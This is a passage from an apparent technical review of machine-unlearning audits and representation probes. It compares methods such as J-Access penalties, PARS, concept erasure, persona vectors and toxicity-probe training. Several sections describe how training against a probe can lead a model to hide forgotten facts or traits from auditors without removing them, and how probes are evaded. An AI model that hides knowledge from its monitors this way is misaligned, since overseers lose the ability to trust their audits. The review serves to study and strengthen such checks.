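D contains the squared change in each weight, and F and R contain each weight's importance for the forget set and the retain set. Over 30 TOFU models, FRAG had a correlation of −0.78 with the knowledge regained after relearning, compared with −0.36 for the plain distance between old and new weights. J-Access's weaker correlation of +0.35 came from a different pool of models, so it is not directly comparable with FRAG's. Chen and colleagues say that FRAG mainly separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them, and ranks the second group only coarsely. Most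 common unlearning methods are in the second group, where J-Access has some within-method forecasting power.

J-Access barely predicts which individual facts will revive. Song and colleagues measured how often a fact that later revived had scored higher than a fact in the same model that didn't. Chance is 0.5. J-Access with the longer word list scored 0.555, and the ordinary logit lens scored 0.548. When they fixed the prediction's direction in advance, J-Access fell to 0.504. The model's own probability for the answer did slightly better, at 0.582, and adding J-Access to a combination of the other predictors improved the result by 0.0002.

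A score can predict which models will recover more facts, yet do no better than chance at predicting which facts within a model will recover. If every fact in one model has a 20% chance of reviving and every fact in another has a 60% chance, a score can separate the two models perfectly, but it can't rank the facts within either model because they all have the same chance. Song and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would produce this pattern. Earlier work indicates that fine-tuning methods disable a retrieval path that many facts share but leave the stored facts in place. Relearning a few facts would reopen the path, and which other facts come back first would then depend on the details of the fine-tuning.

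If that is right, a developer can use J-Access to help decide which models to put through a relearning test, but not to certify that one person's record is gone.

### Training against the score

The optimization test adds a penalty on access to the unlearning loss:

L = L_unlearn + λ·L_access

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty during training. A count of facts in the top k changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't follow it, just as it couldn't follow the rounded error score in the earlier image-defense example. Song and colleagues therefore optimized the lens reading directly by training on a differentiable version of J-Access, and measured ordinary J-Access afterwards. They ran λ = 0, 5 and 10 with three random seeds each, and compared the results with models made by ordinary unlearning methods.

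| Model | J-Access | UDS | General ability | Revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.283 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.347 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.387 |
| GradDiff, high UDS | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.025 |
| GradDiff, low UDS | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.800 |
| RMU, high UDS | 0.05 | 0.99 | not given | 0.000 |
| RMU, low UDS | 0.59 | 0.17 | not given | 0.695 |
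| IdkDPO (trained to prefer "I don't know") | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.020 |

As λ rose from 0 to 10, J-Access fell by 0.12, revival rose by 0.104, UDS hardly changed and general ability fell by 0.06. Among the GradDiff models, which were never trained on J-Access, those with low J-Access also had low revival. A straight line between the two GradDiff groups implies that a 0.12 fall in J-Access should cut revival by about 0.18, but revival rose in the penalized models.

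Song and colleagues conclude that the model learned to hide its knowledge from the audit, mainly because UDS stayed flat. In the audit, low J-Access usually came with high UDS because deeper unlearning caused both. In the penalty experiment, J-Access fell without the usual rise in UDS. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form of Goodhart's law predicts this result, since training lowered J-Access directly without deepening the unlearning.

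The two-dimensional example also suggests how hiding a fact could make it easier to recover. Suppose the forgetting loss is ½(v·h)², which is lowest when the model no longer outputs the fact. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is (v·h)·v. If a penalty on access first rotates the hidden state until it is perpendicular to v, this gradient becomes zero, and the forgetting loss stops acting on the fact while it is still fully stored. Without the penalty, the same loss might have kept shrinking the fact, so adding the penalty could leave more of it to recover.

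But an auditor could still easily tell the penalized models from the gold model. At λ = 10 their J-Access is 0.55, so the lens still detects more than half of the original gap. Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 lowered the score by only 0.02. If the network could easily move facts to where the lens can't detect them, a strong penalty should have pushed the score much closer to zero. High-UDS GradDiff and RMU models reached 0.09 and 0.05 with no penalty on access.

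### Other explanations for the rise in revival

The penalty may have competed with the forgetting loss. Both losses act on the same weights, so with a large λ some of each update lowers the lens reading at the expense of forgetting. Revival could then rise because the model forgot less thoroughly, without any information moving to a new place. If so, UDS should fall as λ grows, but it went from 0.75 to 0.78 and back to 0.76. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because pushing hidden states away from what the lens reads may also push them away from what the original model can decode, which would raise UDS and mask a loss of forgetting elsewhere.

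Damage to the model could also explain some of the rise in revival. General ability fell from 0.53 to 0.47 in the penalty experiment, and some facts may have gone missing only because a damaged model answers badly. Fine-tuning repairs that sort of damage and so brings the answers back. In an extreme case from Chen and colleagues, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set without protecting anything else, left a small Llama model with a general-ability score of 0.199. Retraining it on retain data alone raised that score to 0.598 and its score for forgotten knowledge from 0.086 to 0.284. The loss of 0.06 in the penalty experiment is far smaller, so damage is unlikely to explain the whole rise in revival.

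The way revival is counted might also matter. If only facts the model had stopped answering are counted, the penalty could change which facts those are. Suppose the unpenalized model stops answering 60 of 100 facts and 17 of them revive, a rate of 28%. Suppose the penalized model stops answering the same 60 and another 15 that it has barely suppressed. If the same 17 revive along with 12 of the new ones, the rate is 29 out of 75, or 39%. The rate is higher even though no fact has become easier to recover and the penalized model answers fewer of the 100 facts after relearning, 54 against the unpenalized model's 57. Counting correct answers over a fixed list of facts would rule out this effect.

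The effect is also small for an experiment with three seeds per setting. By a standard t-test, the difference in revival between λ = 0 and λ = 10 is significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 0.046. The steady rise across the three settings adds little evidence, because three averages in random order would rise steadily one time in six. All the data come from TOFU, whose largest forget set covers twenty invented authors. Facts about one author probably revive together, so hundreds of questions may provide little more evidence than twenty independent cases would.

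A developer could separate most of these explanations by training with a placebo penalty, which would apply the same penalty to the matched decoy words that Song and colleagues already used in the audit. If revival rose as much with the decoys as with the real concept tokens, the likely cause would be competition or damage. If it rose only with the real tokens, that would suggest hiding. The developer could also refit the lens on the penalized models. If J-Access then rose back to 0.67, training had mostly moved the facts away from the old lens.

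The weights could provide further evidence on whether the penalty mainly did damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's loss to its weights on three kinds of text: the forget set, related material from the same field that the model should keep, and general text. For RMU on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the changes were 7.05%, 6.04% and 0.24%, respectively. A penalty that mainly did damage should increase the second and third figures more than the first. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a large change on the forget set doesn't prove removal, so this test could support the damage explanation but couldn't confirm that the penalty had removed anything.

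The experiment shows that, within this range, a lower J-Access no longer meant less revival once training had targeted J-Access directly. A developer who used the score to compare these nine runs would have preferred the ones that recovered most. The experiment does not establish the cause, and the claim that the network moved its knowledge to where the lens cannot detect it still needs the control experiments.

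### A score of 0.78 on UDS

The models with λ = 5 had an average UDS of 0.78, just above the 0.77 cutoff that Lee and colleagues suggest for calling a model erased. The unpenalized models averaged 0.75, just below it. Yet the penalized models recovered 34.7% of the held-out facts, compared with 28.3% for the unpenalized ones, so anyone who applied the cutoff would have passed only the models that recovered more.

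This is a good reason not to read 0.77 as a guarantee, since a model that has erased a set of facts shouldn't get a third of them back after training on other facts. It is weaker evidence about whether UDS itself can be gamed, because the penalty targeted J-Access and a difference of 0.03 between averages of three seeds could easily be noise. Lee and colleagues also set the cutoff in a different study, on models that had not gone through unlearning, and never calibrated it against revival, so it may be the wrong cutoff for predicting revival.

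IdkDPO had a UDS of 0.81, only slightly higher than that of the λ = 5 models, but it revived just 2% of the facts. Their J-Access scores were much further apart, at 0.15 and 0.57. Even in the experiment that counts against J-Access as a training target, it therefore carried information that UDS lacked. An auditor with both scores would have had good reason to distrust the λ = 5 models' UDS of 0.78.

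### A forecast that did lead to a better method

Chen and colleagues had more success turning a forecast into a method. They built forget-retain pruning, which sets weights to zero if they matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. It ranks weights using the same importance measures as FRAG. They then attacked a pruned small Llama model by retraining it on a mixture of forget and retain data. After the attack, it scored 0.201 on forgotten knowledge, compared with 0.331 for a model treated with NPO that had about the same general ability before the attack. The gold model scored 0.071.

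Pruning by importance is a less direct form of optimization than Song and colleagues' penalty, because no gradient passes through FRAG. It also has a causal reason to work. The gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to the activation feeding into it, so retraining on retain data can barely change weights that are active only on forgotten content. An edit to those weights should survive that attack, whereas a low lens reading does not itself stop a fact from coming back. The protection weakens when the attacker also has forget data that activates the same weights, so the mixed attack is a harder test.

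Pruning lowers general ability, and retraining doesn't restore all of it. After the mixed attack, the pruned Llama model scored 0.526 on general ability, compared with 0.600 for the NPO model. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest version of pruning lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%. This damage may explain some of the resistance, but the comparison at matched ability suggests it doesn't explain all of it.

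## Training against a probe that keeps learning

The J-Access penalty lowered the J-Access score, but more of the forgotten facts came back after relearning. One possible remedy is to keep retraining the probe as the model changes, so that it can find information that has moved. Researchers first tried this on an older problem, removing information about an author's race, gender or age from a network's representation of a text.

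### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks on tweets. An encoder turns each tweet into a vector, and a classifier uses the vector for some task, such as predicting whether the tweet is positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the author's race from the same vector. Both learn at once:

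Adversary: minimize L_race

Encoder and task classifier: minimize L_task − λ·L_race

L_race is the adversary's error. The encoder receives the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, so it is optimized directly against a probe that keeps learning.

After 50 passes over the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so by that measure the encoder had removed race completely. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%. They found the same pattern for other tasks and attributes, with the adversary near 50% each time.

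| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, ordinary training | Fresh classifier, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Detecting mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Detecting mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Detecting mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race and gender. For race in the sentiment task, the fresh classifier's margin over chance fell from 14.5 points to 6. For gender, it fell only from 10.1 to 8.5. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped in some settings and made others worse. Using five adversaries at once lowered the classifier's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task.

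Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned what the fresh classifier had found. Elazar was one of the group. They repeated the gender and age experiments and then tested the classifiers on other collections of text. After adversarial training, gender accuracy was 53.7% on held-out tweets from the original collection, but between 48% and 53% on other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Classifiers trained on the ordinary encoder, with no adversary, did hardly better on the new collections. Barrett and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent leakage came from accidental correlations in one sample. (Age on blogs was an exception, at 55.1%.)

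They did not repeat the race experiments, where the labels were closely tied to dialect and so easier to predict from text. Their reply also does not undermine Elazar and Goldberg's main comparison. A classifier no more powerful than the adversary extracted more information from the same vectors, so the adversary's 49.0% was not a valid measurement even for the data it had trained on. But a fresh probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what the network encodes in general unless the probe also works on new data.

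### A bias measure with one direction

A fixed measure is much easier to satisfy. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a single vector, a standard measure of gender bias was a word's projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she":

bias(w) = w·(he − she)

Bolukbasi and colleagues reduced measured gender bias in word embeddings by setting the projection onto the gender direction to zero for words that should be neutral. Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods scored well on this measure. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of words with the first method and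 85.6% with the second. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively, compared with about 98% before debiasing.

Gonen and Goldberg explain that changing one direction out of hundreds barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

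Some of this accuracy would probably remain in an embedding with no gender information. The most biased words include "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "training camp" and "teammates" on the other, so a classifier could do well by separating words about family and clothing from words about sport. This matters little for Gonen and Goldberg's purpose, because a program that screens résumés could discriminate using those same associations. But as a measurement of hidden gender information, 92.5% is an upper estimate, and no one had a gold embedding to compare with.

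### Why refitting makes hiding harder

The earlier two-dimensional example needs only some noise to show what refitting changes. A model stores a fact s, either +1 or −1, as a vector of length ρ at an angle θ from the first axis, and each coordinate also carries random noise with standard deviation σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracies are:

Fixed probe along the first axis: Φ(ρ·cos θ / σ)

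Probe refitted after every change: Φ(ρ / σ)

When ρ equals σ and θ is zero, both probes are right 84% of the time. Rotating the vector by 81 degrees lowers the fixed probe's accuracy to 56%, even though the fact is still stored at full strength. The refitted probe stays at 84% because its accuracy doesn't depend on θ, so a model trained against it gains nothing by rotating the vector. Training can lower the refitted probe's accuracy to 56% only by shrinking ρ to 0.15σ, which destroys most of the information.

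Training against a probe that keeps learning works only if the probe updates often enough. Suppose each training step can rotate the vector that encodes a fact by 30 degrees, and the probe updates after every third step. Just before each update, the vector is 90 degrees from the direction the probe last learned, so the probe cannot detect the fact. The developer sees the probe performing at chance, although the vector has only rotated and is still at full length. A new probe trained on the finished model would find the fact immediately, because the vector no longer moves.

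Something like this may have happened in the tweet experiments, since the fresh classifier differed from the adversary mainly in learning from an encoder that had stopped changing. The evidence is mixed. Elazar and Goldberg tried giving the adversary a head start and restarting it periodically, and neither helped. They also found rarer words in the tweets that fresh classifiers consistently got right. An encoder gets few updates on rare words, so it may not have had time to remove the information the adversary was targeting from them.

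Adversarial training of image classifiers worked only with a strong enough attack, and a retrained probe has to meet the same condition.

### A probe that writes, and a loss that opposes it

Reisizadeh and colleagues brought this approach to unlearning. Their free-text probe, which found so much in RMU models, is a new copy of the model's final linear layer attached to an earlier layer ℓ. It learns to predict the next word of the correct answer from the hidden state there:

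minimize over W_ℓ: average of −Σ log P(a_t | h_ℓ(q, a_<t))

Here q is the question, a_t is the answer's t-th token, and a_<t is the part of the answer before it. The probe is trained on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested on the other 20%. It is linear at each step, but it ranks the entire vocabulary and writes whole answers one token at a time. For a question about a party in 2005, models treated with three methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. In all three cases, a probe at layer 28 of 32 produced 2005.

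To explain such results, they prove a theorem about the last hidden state, and half of it is the ε² limit on outputs mentioned with the Jacobian lens. They split the state into an average, a signal μ that depends on the sensitive fact S, and random deviations, one of which has variance τ² along the signal's direction. The theorem gives two bounds on mutual information:

Information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½·log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

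Information about S in the output, given the context ≤ ε²·Var(μ)

N(μ) is the entropy power of the signal, which equals its variance if the signal is normally distributed. As before, ε measures how unevenly the token scores change when the hidden state moves along the signal's direction. With a variance of 4, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 0.80 nats of information about the fact (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the output carries at most 0.0004 nats. The first bound depends on the layers that compute the hidden state and the second on the output layer, so training can lower one without changing the other.

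The formal result is weaker than it looks. The theorem assumes that deviations in the hidden state are random and independent of the context, but a language model computes its hidden state from the context without randomness, so they can't be both. Also, in Reisizadeh and colleagues' model, the output depends on S only through the context, so given the context, the output gives no further information about S, whatever ε is. The first bound is empty for a fact with a fixed list of possible values, such as yes or no, because the entropy power of such a signal is zero. The idea still holds despite these problems, and Yong and colleagues' construction establishes it exactly for an output layer that ignores some direction. But language models usually have many more tokens in their vocabulary than hidden dimensions, so their output layers may not completely ignore any direction. A version for nearly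 ignored directions would therefore be useful.

Their method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), adds the probe to the training loss:

φ*(θ) = the probe weights that minimize L_probe(θ, φ)

minimize over θ: L_forget + α·L_retain − β·L_probe(θ, φ*(θ))

The symbol θ now stands for the model's weights and φ for the probes' weights. L_probe is the probes' error in predicting the forget-set text, averaged over four chosen layers. In the inner optimization, the probes are trained to be the best possible for the current model. In the outer one, the model is changed so that even those probes predict the text poorly. L_forget is the NPO loss, so plain NPO is a natural control. PARS added about two hours of training on at most eight data-center processors and increased memory use by up to 50%.

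### What PARS achieved

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested PARS on TOFU and on MUSE-News, a benchmark for forgetting BBC news articles. To test relearning, they fine-tuned the model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set and then scored it on the forget set. SAM, a competing method, supplements NPO with training meant to stop small weight changes from undoing the forgetting. Lower scores are better throughout the table.

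| Measure | Original | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, correct answers | 26.7 | 18.6 | not tested | 13.0 |
| TOFU, correct answers after relearning | not applicable | 20.4 | not tested | 20.4 |
| TOFU, leakage within 64 sampled answers | 84.3 | 75.9 | not tested | 73.7 |
| MUSE-News, verbatim recall | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| MUSE-News, verbatim recall after relearning | not applicable | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
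| MUSE-News, question answering | 63.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE-News, question answering after relearning | not applicable | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |

On TOFU, PARS initially forgot more than NPO, with the probe term lowering its score by 5.6 points, but after 75 steps of fine-tuning to test relearning, both scored 20.4. An auditor who ran only the ordinary test, without relearning, would have preferred PARS.

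The MUSE-News result is much better. PARS started level with the other methods on verbatim recall and ended 14.5 points below SAM. General damage is an unlikely cause, because the three methods kept about the same ability on the retain set (41.7 for PARS, 41.8 for NPO and 42.6 for SAM). Relearning was not part of the PARS objective either, so it is a held-out measure. It improved after direct optimization of an internal measure, whereas the J-Access penalty had the opposite result.

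It is unclear how much of the remaining 26.8 is recovered memory, because the model also learns new material during the relearning test. GradDiff scored 22.5 on verbatim recall before relearning and 73.2 after it, well above the original model's 56.3. A model can't recover more than it once had, so some of the 73.2 must be new learning. Running the same 75 steps on a gold model would show how much. The tables also give single values with no spread between runs, so a gap of two or three points, such as the one between PARS and NPO on sampled TOFU answers, may be due to chance.

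The paper's introduction claims larger gains than its tables show. It reports that PARS cut verbatim recall after relearning by 61% relative to SAM, and question answering by 19%. In the tables, recall drops from 41.3 to 26.8, a cut of 35%, and question answering from 50.1 to 45.3, a cut of 10%. The introduction also reports an 82.7% reduction in leakage within 64 samples on TOFU, where the table implies 13% relative to the original model and 3% relative to NPO. The appendix gives no other basis for these percentages, so the table values are the ones to use. The introduction's claim of perfect forgetting on TOFU is also hard to reconcile with a score of 13.0, unless a model never trained on the TOFU authors would score about the same.

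### A membership score of −104.6

One number in the TOFU results is far outside the range of the others. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a membership-inference test called Min-K%++, in which each token gets the score

(log p(token) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The test averages the lowest 40% of token scores. The original model scored −1.8, the four competing methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. The table treats lower as better.

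In the usual version of the test, μ and σ weight each possible token by its probability. A score near −100 then requires a very particular kind of prediction, such as 99.99% on one wrong token and the rest split equally among ten others, including the right one. So the PARS model was probably almost certain of a wrong token on at least some of the forget-set text.

A model never trained on an invented author would have no basis for such certainty. Asked for the author's birthplace, it would spread its probability over many plausible cities, and the true one would get an unremarkable score. The −104.6 therefore looks more like an unusual trace of training than like removal. It could even defeat the purpose of a deletion request, because anyone who ran the test on a collection of documents could pick out the supposedly forgotten ones by their extreme scores. A gold model would settle the question,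 and training one on TOFU takes little compute, but the comparison doesn't include one. *OpenUnlearning* gave GradDiff a very poor privacy score for a similar overshoot.

The probe term is the likely source, since NPO alone scored −3.6. If the probes were optimal at every step, their error would have a ceiling, because a probe can always ignore the hidden state and guess from word frequencies. If a probe lags behind, the model can push the probe's error past that ceiling by moving hidden states to where the old probe is confidently wrong. If the model's own output layer maps those states to predictions in much the same way, the model will be confidently wrong too. The appendix gives the learning rate and the number of training passes but not the number of probe updates per model update. Comparing the probes' final error with that of a word-frequency guesser would show whether training had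 gone past the ceiling.

Fairness researchers have faced the same question of how low a probe's reading should go. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained representations to contain no demographic information and checked them with several kinds of newly trained probes. Aiming to remove all demographic information is harmful when an outcome is more common in one group than in another. If a model makes positive predictions equally often in both groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in the true frequencies. If the true frequencies are 60% and 20%, the error rates must add up to at least 40%.

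Their experiments support this. They dropped half of the positive examples in one group from a dataset, then trained the model to remove all group information from its representations. The probe's score fell from 0.77 to 0.52 (0.5 is chance), but the model's task score also fell, from 0.90 to 0.71, and the gap in error rates between the groups rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Equalizing the representations only among people with the same outcome left the probe at 0.68, but kept the task score at 0.89 and the gap at 0.03. Some group information belongs in an accurate model, much as a gold image classifier can distinguish a class it never trained on. A loss like that of PARS rewards any increase in the probe's error and has no term to stop the increase at the right level.

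### Probes of another kind

Even if a probe is refit perfectly as the model changes, the model may still store information in a form that only another type of probe can read. Suppose a model picks a random number a, either +1 or −1, and stores the fact s as h = (a, a·s). The average hidden state is (0, 0) for both values of s. A linear probe trained in the usual way ends up with weights of zero and does no better than guessing, however often the developer refits it. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two coordinates gets a²·s, which always equals s.

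In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender information from word representations so that linear classifiers could not predict it. A non-linear classifier still predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. They then trained the erasure against a non-linear adversary with a particular kernel, the formula it uses to compare two vectors. This protected against adversaries with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender.

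The problem has persisted. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) applied several non-linear probes to the results of earlier erasure methods, including adversarial training, and used the score of the most accurate probe each time. On three text datasets with a fine-tuned BERT model, that probe could still predict race or gender with accuracy 12 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier method.

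Their own method, Obliviator, tries to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute, which would defeat every reader. It minimizes a measure of dependence:

HSIC = trace(K·H·L·H) / n²

K contains the similarity of each pair of the n hidden states, L contains the same for the attribute labels, and H subtracts averages. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the hidden states and labels are independent. In the example above, a linear kernel gives zero and a Gaussian one does not. Probes that were not part of this objective fell close to chance accuracy, while task accuracy fell slightly on some datasets and more on others. But Akbari and colleagues used those probes to decide when to stop, so the probe results were under some selection pressure. Obliviator transforms a model's representations after the model produces them and doesn't change its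 weights, so it can't remove knowledge from a language model by itself.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, give the closest test of a retrained probe in unlearning. Their probe separates passages that a small language model, Pythia-70M, has memorized from paraphrases that it has not. They refitted the probe's direction every 25 steps and penalized any difference along it between the two kinds of passage at the last token. They then trained new probes on the model's states averaged over all tokens. A linear probe reached 95.5% accuracy, and the best of eight kinds of classifier reached 97.9%. These figures should be discounted somewhat, because Rupa and Andy have few passages and count an accuracy below 50% as its mirror image, so that 10% becomes 90%. Even with shuffled labels, their best linear accuracy is 92.9% or higher one time in twenty. When the training also covered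 the averaged states, the linear probe fell to 54.8% at layer 3, but the best non-linear one still reached 78.9%.

They use the mirror image because an accuracy far below chance can be mistaken for erasure. In their own results, a fresh probe at the last layer misclassified every held-out passage, for an accuracy of 0%. An auditor might report that as thorough erasure, even though reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct. The reversal may not work on new passages, though. If training has made the differences between memorized and control passages average out to zero, say 2, −1 and −1 for three pairs, then any pair left out for testing has the opposite sign to the average of the others. A probe fitted to the others always gets it wrong, even if the differences are pure noise. Testing on passages that had no part in the training would distinguish this effect from a real difference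 between memorized and control passages.

PARS has not undergone a comparable test. The published example in which its probe fails, producing "2 Silicon Valley techies" instead of 2005, comes from layer 28, one of the four layers PARS trained against with the same kind of probe. Neighboring layers would be a better place to look, because on the larger Mistral-7B model, Rupa and Andy's probes fell to between 50% and 71.4% at the five layers they had trained on, while the most readable layer outside that set still gave 88.1%. Fitting a non-linear probe to the layers near those PARS trained against, and another in the same way to a gold model for comparison, could show whether PARS removed the news articles or only made them unreadable at the layers it trained against.

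## Trait penalties and feature rewards in language-model training

Developers who train a model to be less toxic, or to make fewer things up, usually want the behavior to change but a probe for it to keep working, so that they notice if the behavior returns. Training can therefore fail by leaving the behavior in place or by making the probe stop working. An unlearning method, by contrast, succeeds when no probe can find the forgotten material.

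### A direction for a trait

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery). Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that needs only the trait's name and a description. The method generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, collects the model's responses to both, and compares the hidden states at each layer:

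v = average h over responses with the trait − average h over responses without it

A hidden state's reading is its projection onto this direction, h·v/‖v‖. With v = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), the projection is 10/5 = 2. The researchers also changed the model's behavior by adding these vectors to its hidden states as it ran. The "evil" vector made it write about unethical acts, and the "hallucination" vector made it invent information.

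Fine-tuning can strengthen such traits by accident. Models trained on one of Anthropic's datasets, which contained wrong answers to math problems, became evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. The projection helped predict such changes, since training on the conversations that activated the sycophancy vector most strongly produced the most sycophantic models. But that evidence comes from models that nobody had optimized for a low projection.

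The obvious way to use the vector in training is to add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

L = L_data + λ·(h·v)/‖v‖

This is direct optimization, since every step pushes the hidden state against v. If the data are full of evil answers, the first term rewards the trait while the second penalizes one way of representing it. A model could satisfy both by expressing the trait through other directions, like the rotated fact in the earlier two-dimensional example.

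Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) came close to testing such a penalty in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, for one pass over the data and altered the gradient at every layer and token during the backward pass. A language model then scored how evil the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

| Change to the gradient along the "evil" vector | Trained on evil answers | Trained on normal answers |
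|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Remove that component | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Force it to lower the projection | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Force it to raise the projection | 96.1 | 97.7 |

The same changes along a random direction made almost no difference. In the second row, the model acquired the trait at nearly full strength even though no gradient acted along the trait's vector, so a mild penalty that only cancelled the data's gradient along that vector would probably not have stopped it. Either the projection rose anyway as a side effect of other changes, or the model expressed the trait in other directions.

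A strong penalty would be more like the third row, where the trait hardly appeared. But when Grant and colleagues continued the forcing for more than one pass, the activations moved far along the axis and the model's answers became incoherent. A penalty on the squared change in projection would avoid this, because it stops pushing once the projection returns to its starting value. However, it would only hold the projection in place, which the second row suggests may not be enough.

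### Adding the trait during training

Anthropic first tried waiting until fine-tuning was over and then subtracting the vector whenever the model ran. This reversed the change in character but lowered the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Preventative steering works better and sounds backwards. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the unwanted vector to the hidden state:

h̃ = h + ε·v

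The developer adds a vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterward. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine and reports that it limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU. The explanation is that the vector already shifts the model in the direction that training on evil data would, so the weights don't have to change to produce that shift.

Suppose a model fits the evil data best at a projection of 3, and its own projection starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning moves it to 3. If the developer adds 3 during training, the model already fits the data, so its own projection stays at 0. If the developer adds 5, training overshoots by moving the model's own projection to −2 to compensate, and it stays there after the developer removes the vector.

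Grant and colleagues found that steering overshoots at the strengths where it protects best. The loss on evil data was lowest at ε = 0.75. At ε = 2 it was 3.97, higher than the 3.70 without steering, so the vector was no longer helping the model fit the data. Yet protection kept improving as ε rose. After three passes over the most extreme data, the model's score for evil was about 92 without steering, 63 at ε = 1, 33 at ε = 2 and 3 at ε = 9. Anthropic's explanation therefore fits weak steering, but at higher strengths much of the protection seems to come from the push in the opposite direction.

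Steering isn't very selective either. In one test, all the evil answers were in capital letters, a harmless trait that the defense should let the model learn. The model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 50.8% with steering at ε = 2.

The steering loss has no term that rewards a low projection, but steering changes the hidden states that the projection measures. This makes the projection misleading, which is another case of the causal form of Goodhart's law. After training, the steered model's projection onto the "evil" vector was 7.0 below the original model's, although its answers scored 33 for evil. An auditor who relied on the projection would have ranked the steered model as less evil than the original model. Grant and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to be evil during training and removes it afterwards. That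 model scored about the same for evil (32), but its projection was 2.2 above the original's.

### Toxicity probes as a penalty and as a judge

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried direct and indirect optimization on the same behavior. They used linear probes to detect toxic replies from the average hidden state at one layer of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training. They trained each probe on 500 replies labeled by a separate text classifier.

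For direct optimization, they fine-tuned the model on toxic internet comments and added the probe's estimate to the loss:

L = L_data + λ·p(h)

Here p(h) is the frozen probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity. For indirect optimization, the original model generated five replies to each prompt, and the probe scored the hidden states behind each reply. Wehner and Fritz used the lowest-scoring reply as the preferred response and the highest-scoring as the rejected one, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, the preference method that Łucki and colleagues used for refusals. As a control, they selected the pairs with the text classifier instead.

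They then counted toxic replies to 100 new prompts and measured how well three kinds of probe still worked: those used in training, held-out ones, and new ones trained on the finished model. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
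|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preference pairs from text classifier | 11% | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs from 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs from 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

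Before training, 22% to 23% of the replies were toxic. The penalty did little to weaken detection or reduce toxicity. A difference of three replies in a hundred could easily be chance, and stronger penalties gave no consistent improvement. With one way of combining ten probes, a penalty ten times as strong gave 42% toxic replies, compared with 40% without a penalty.

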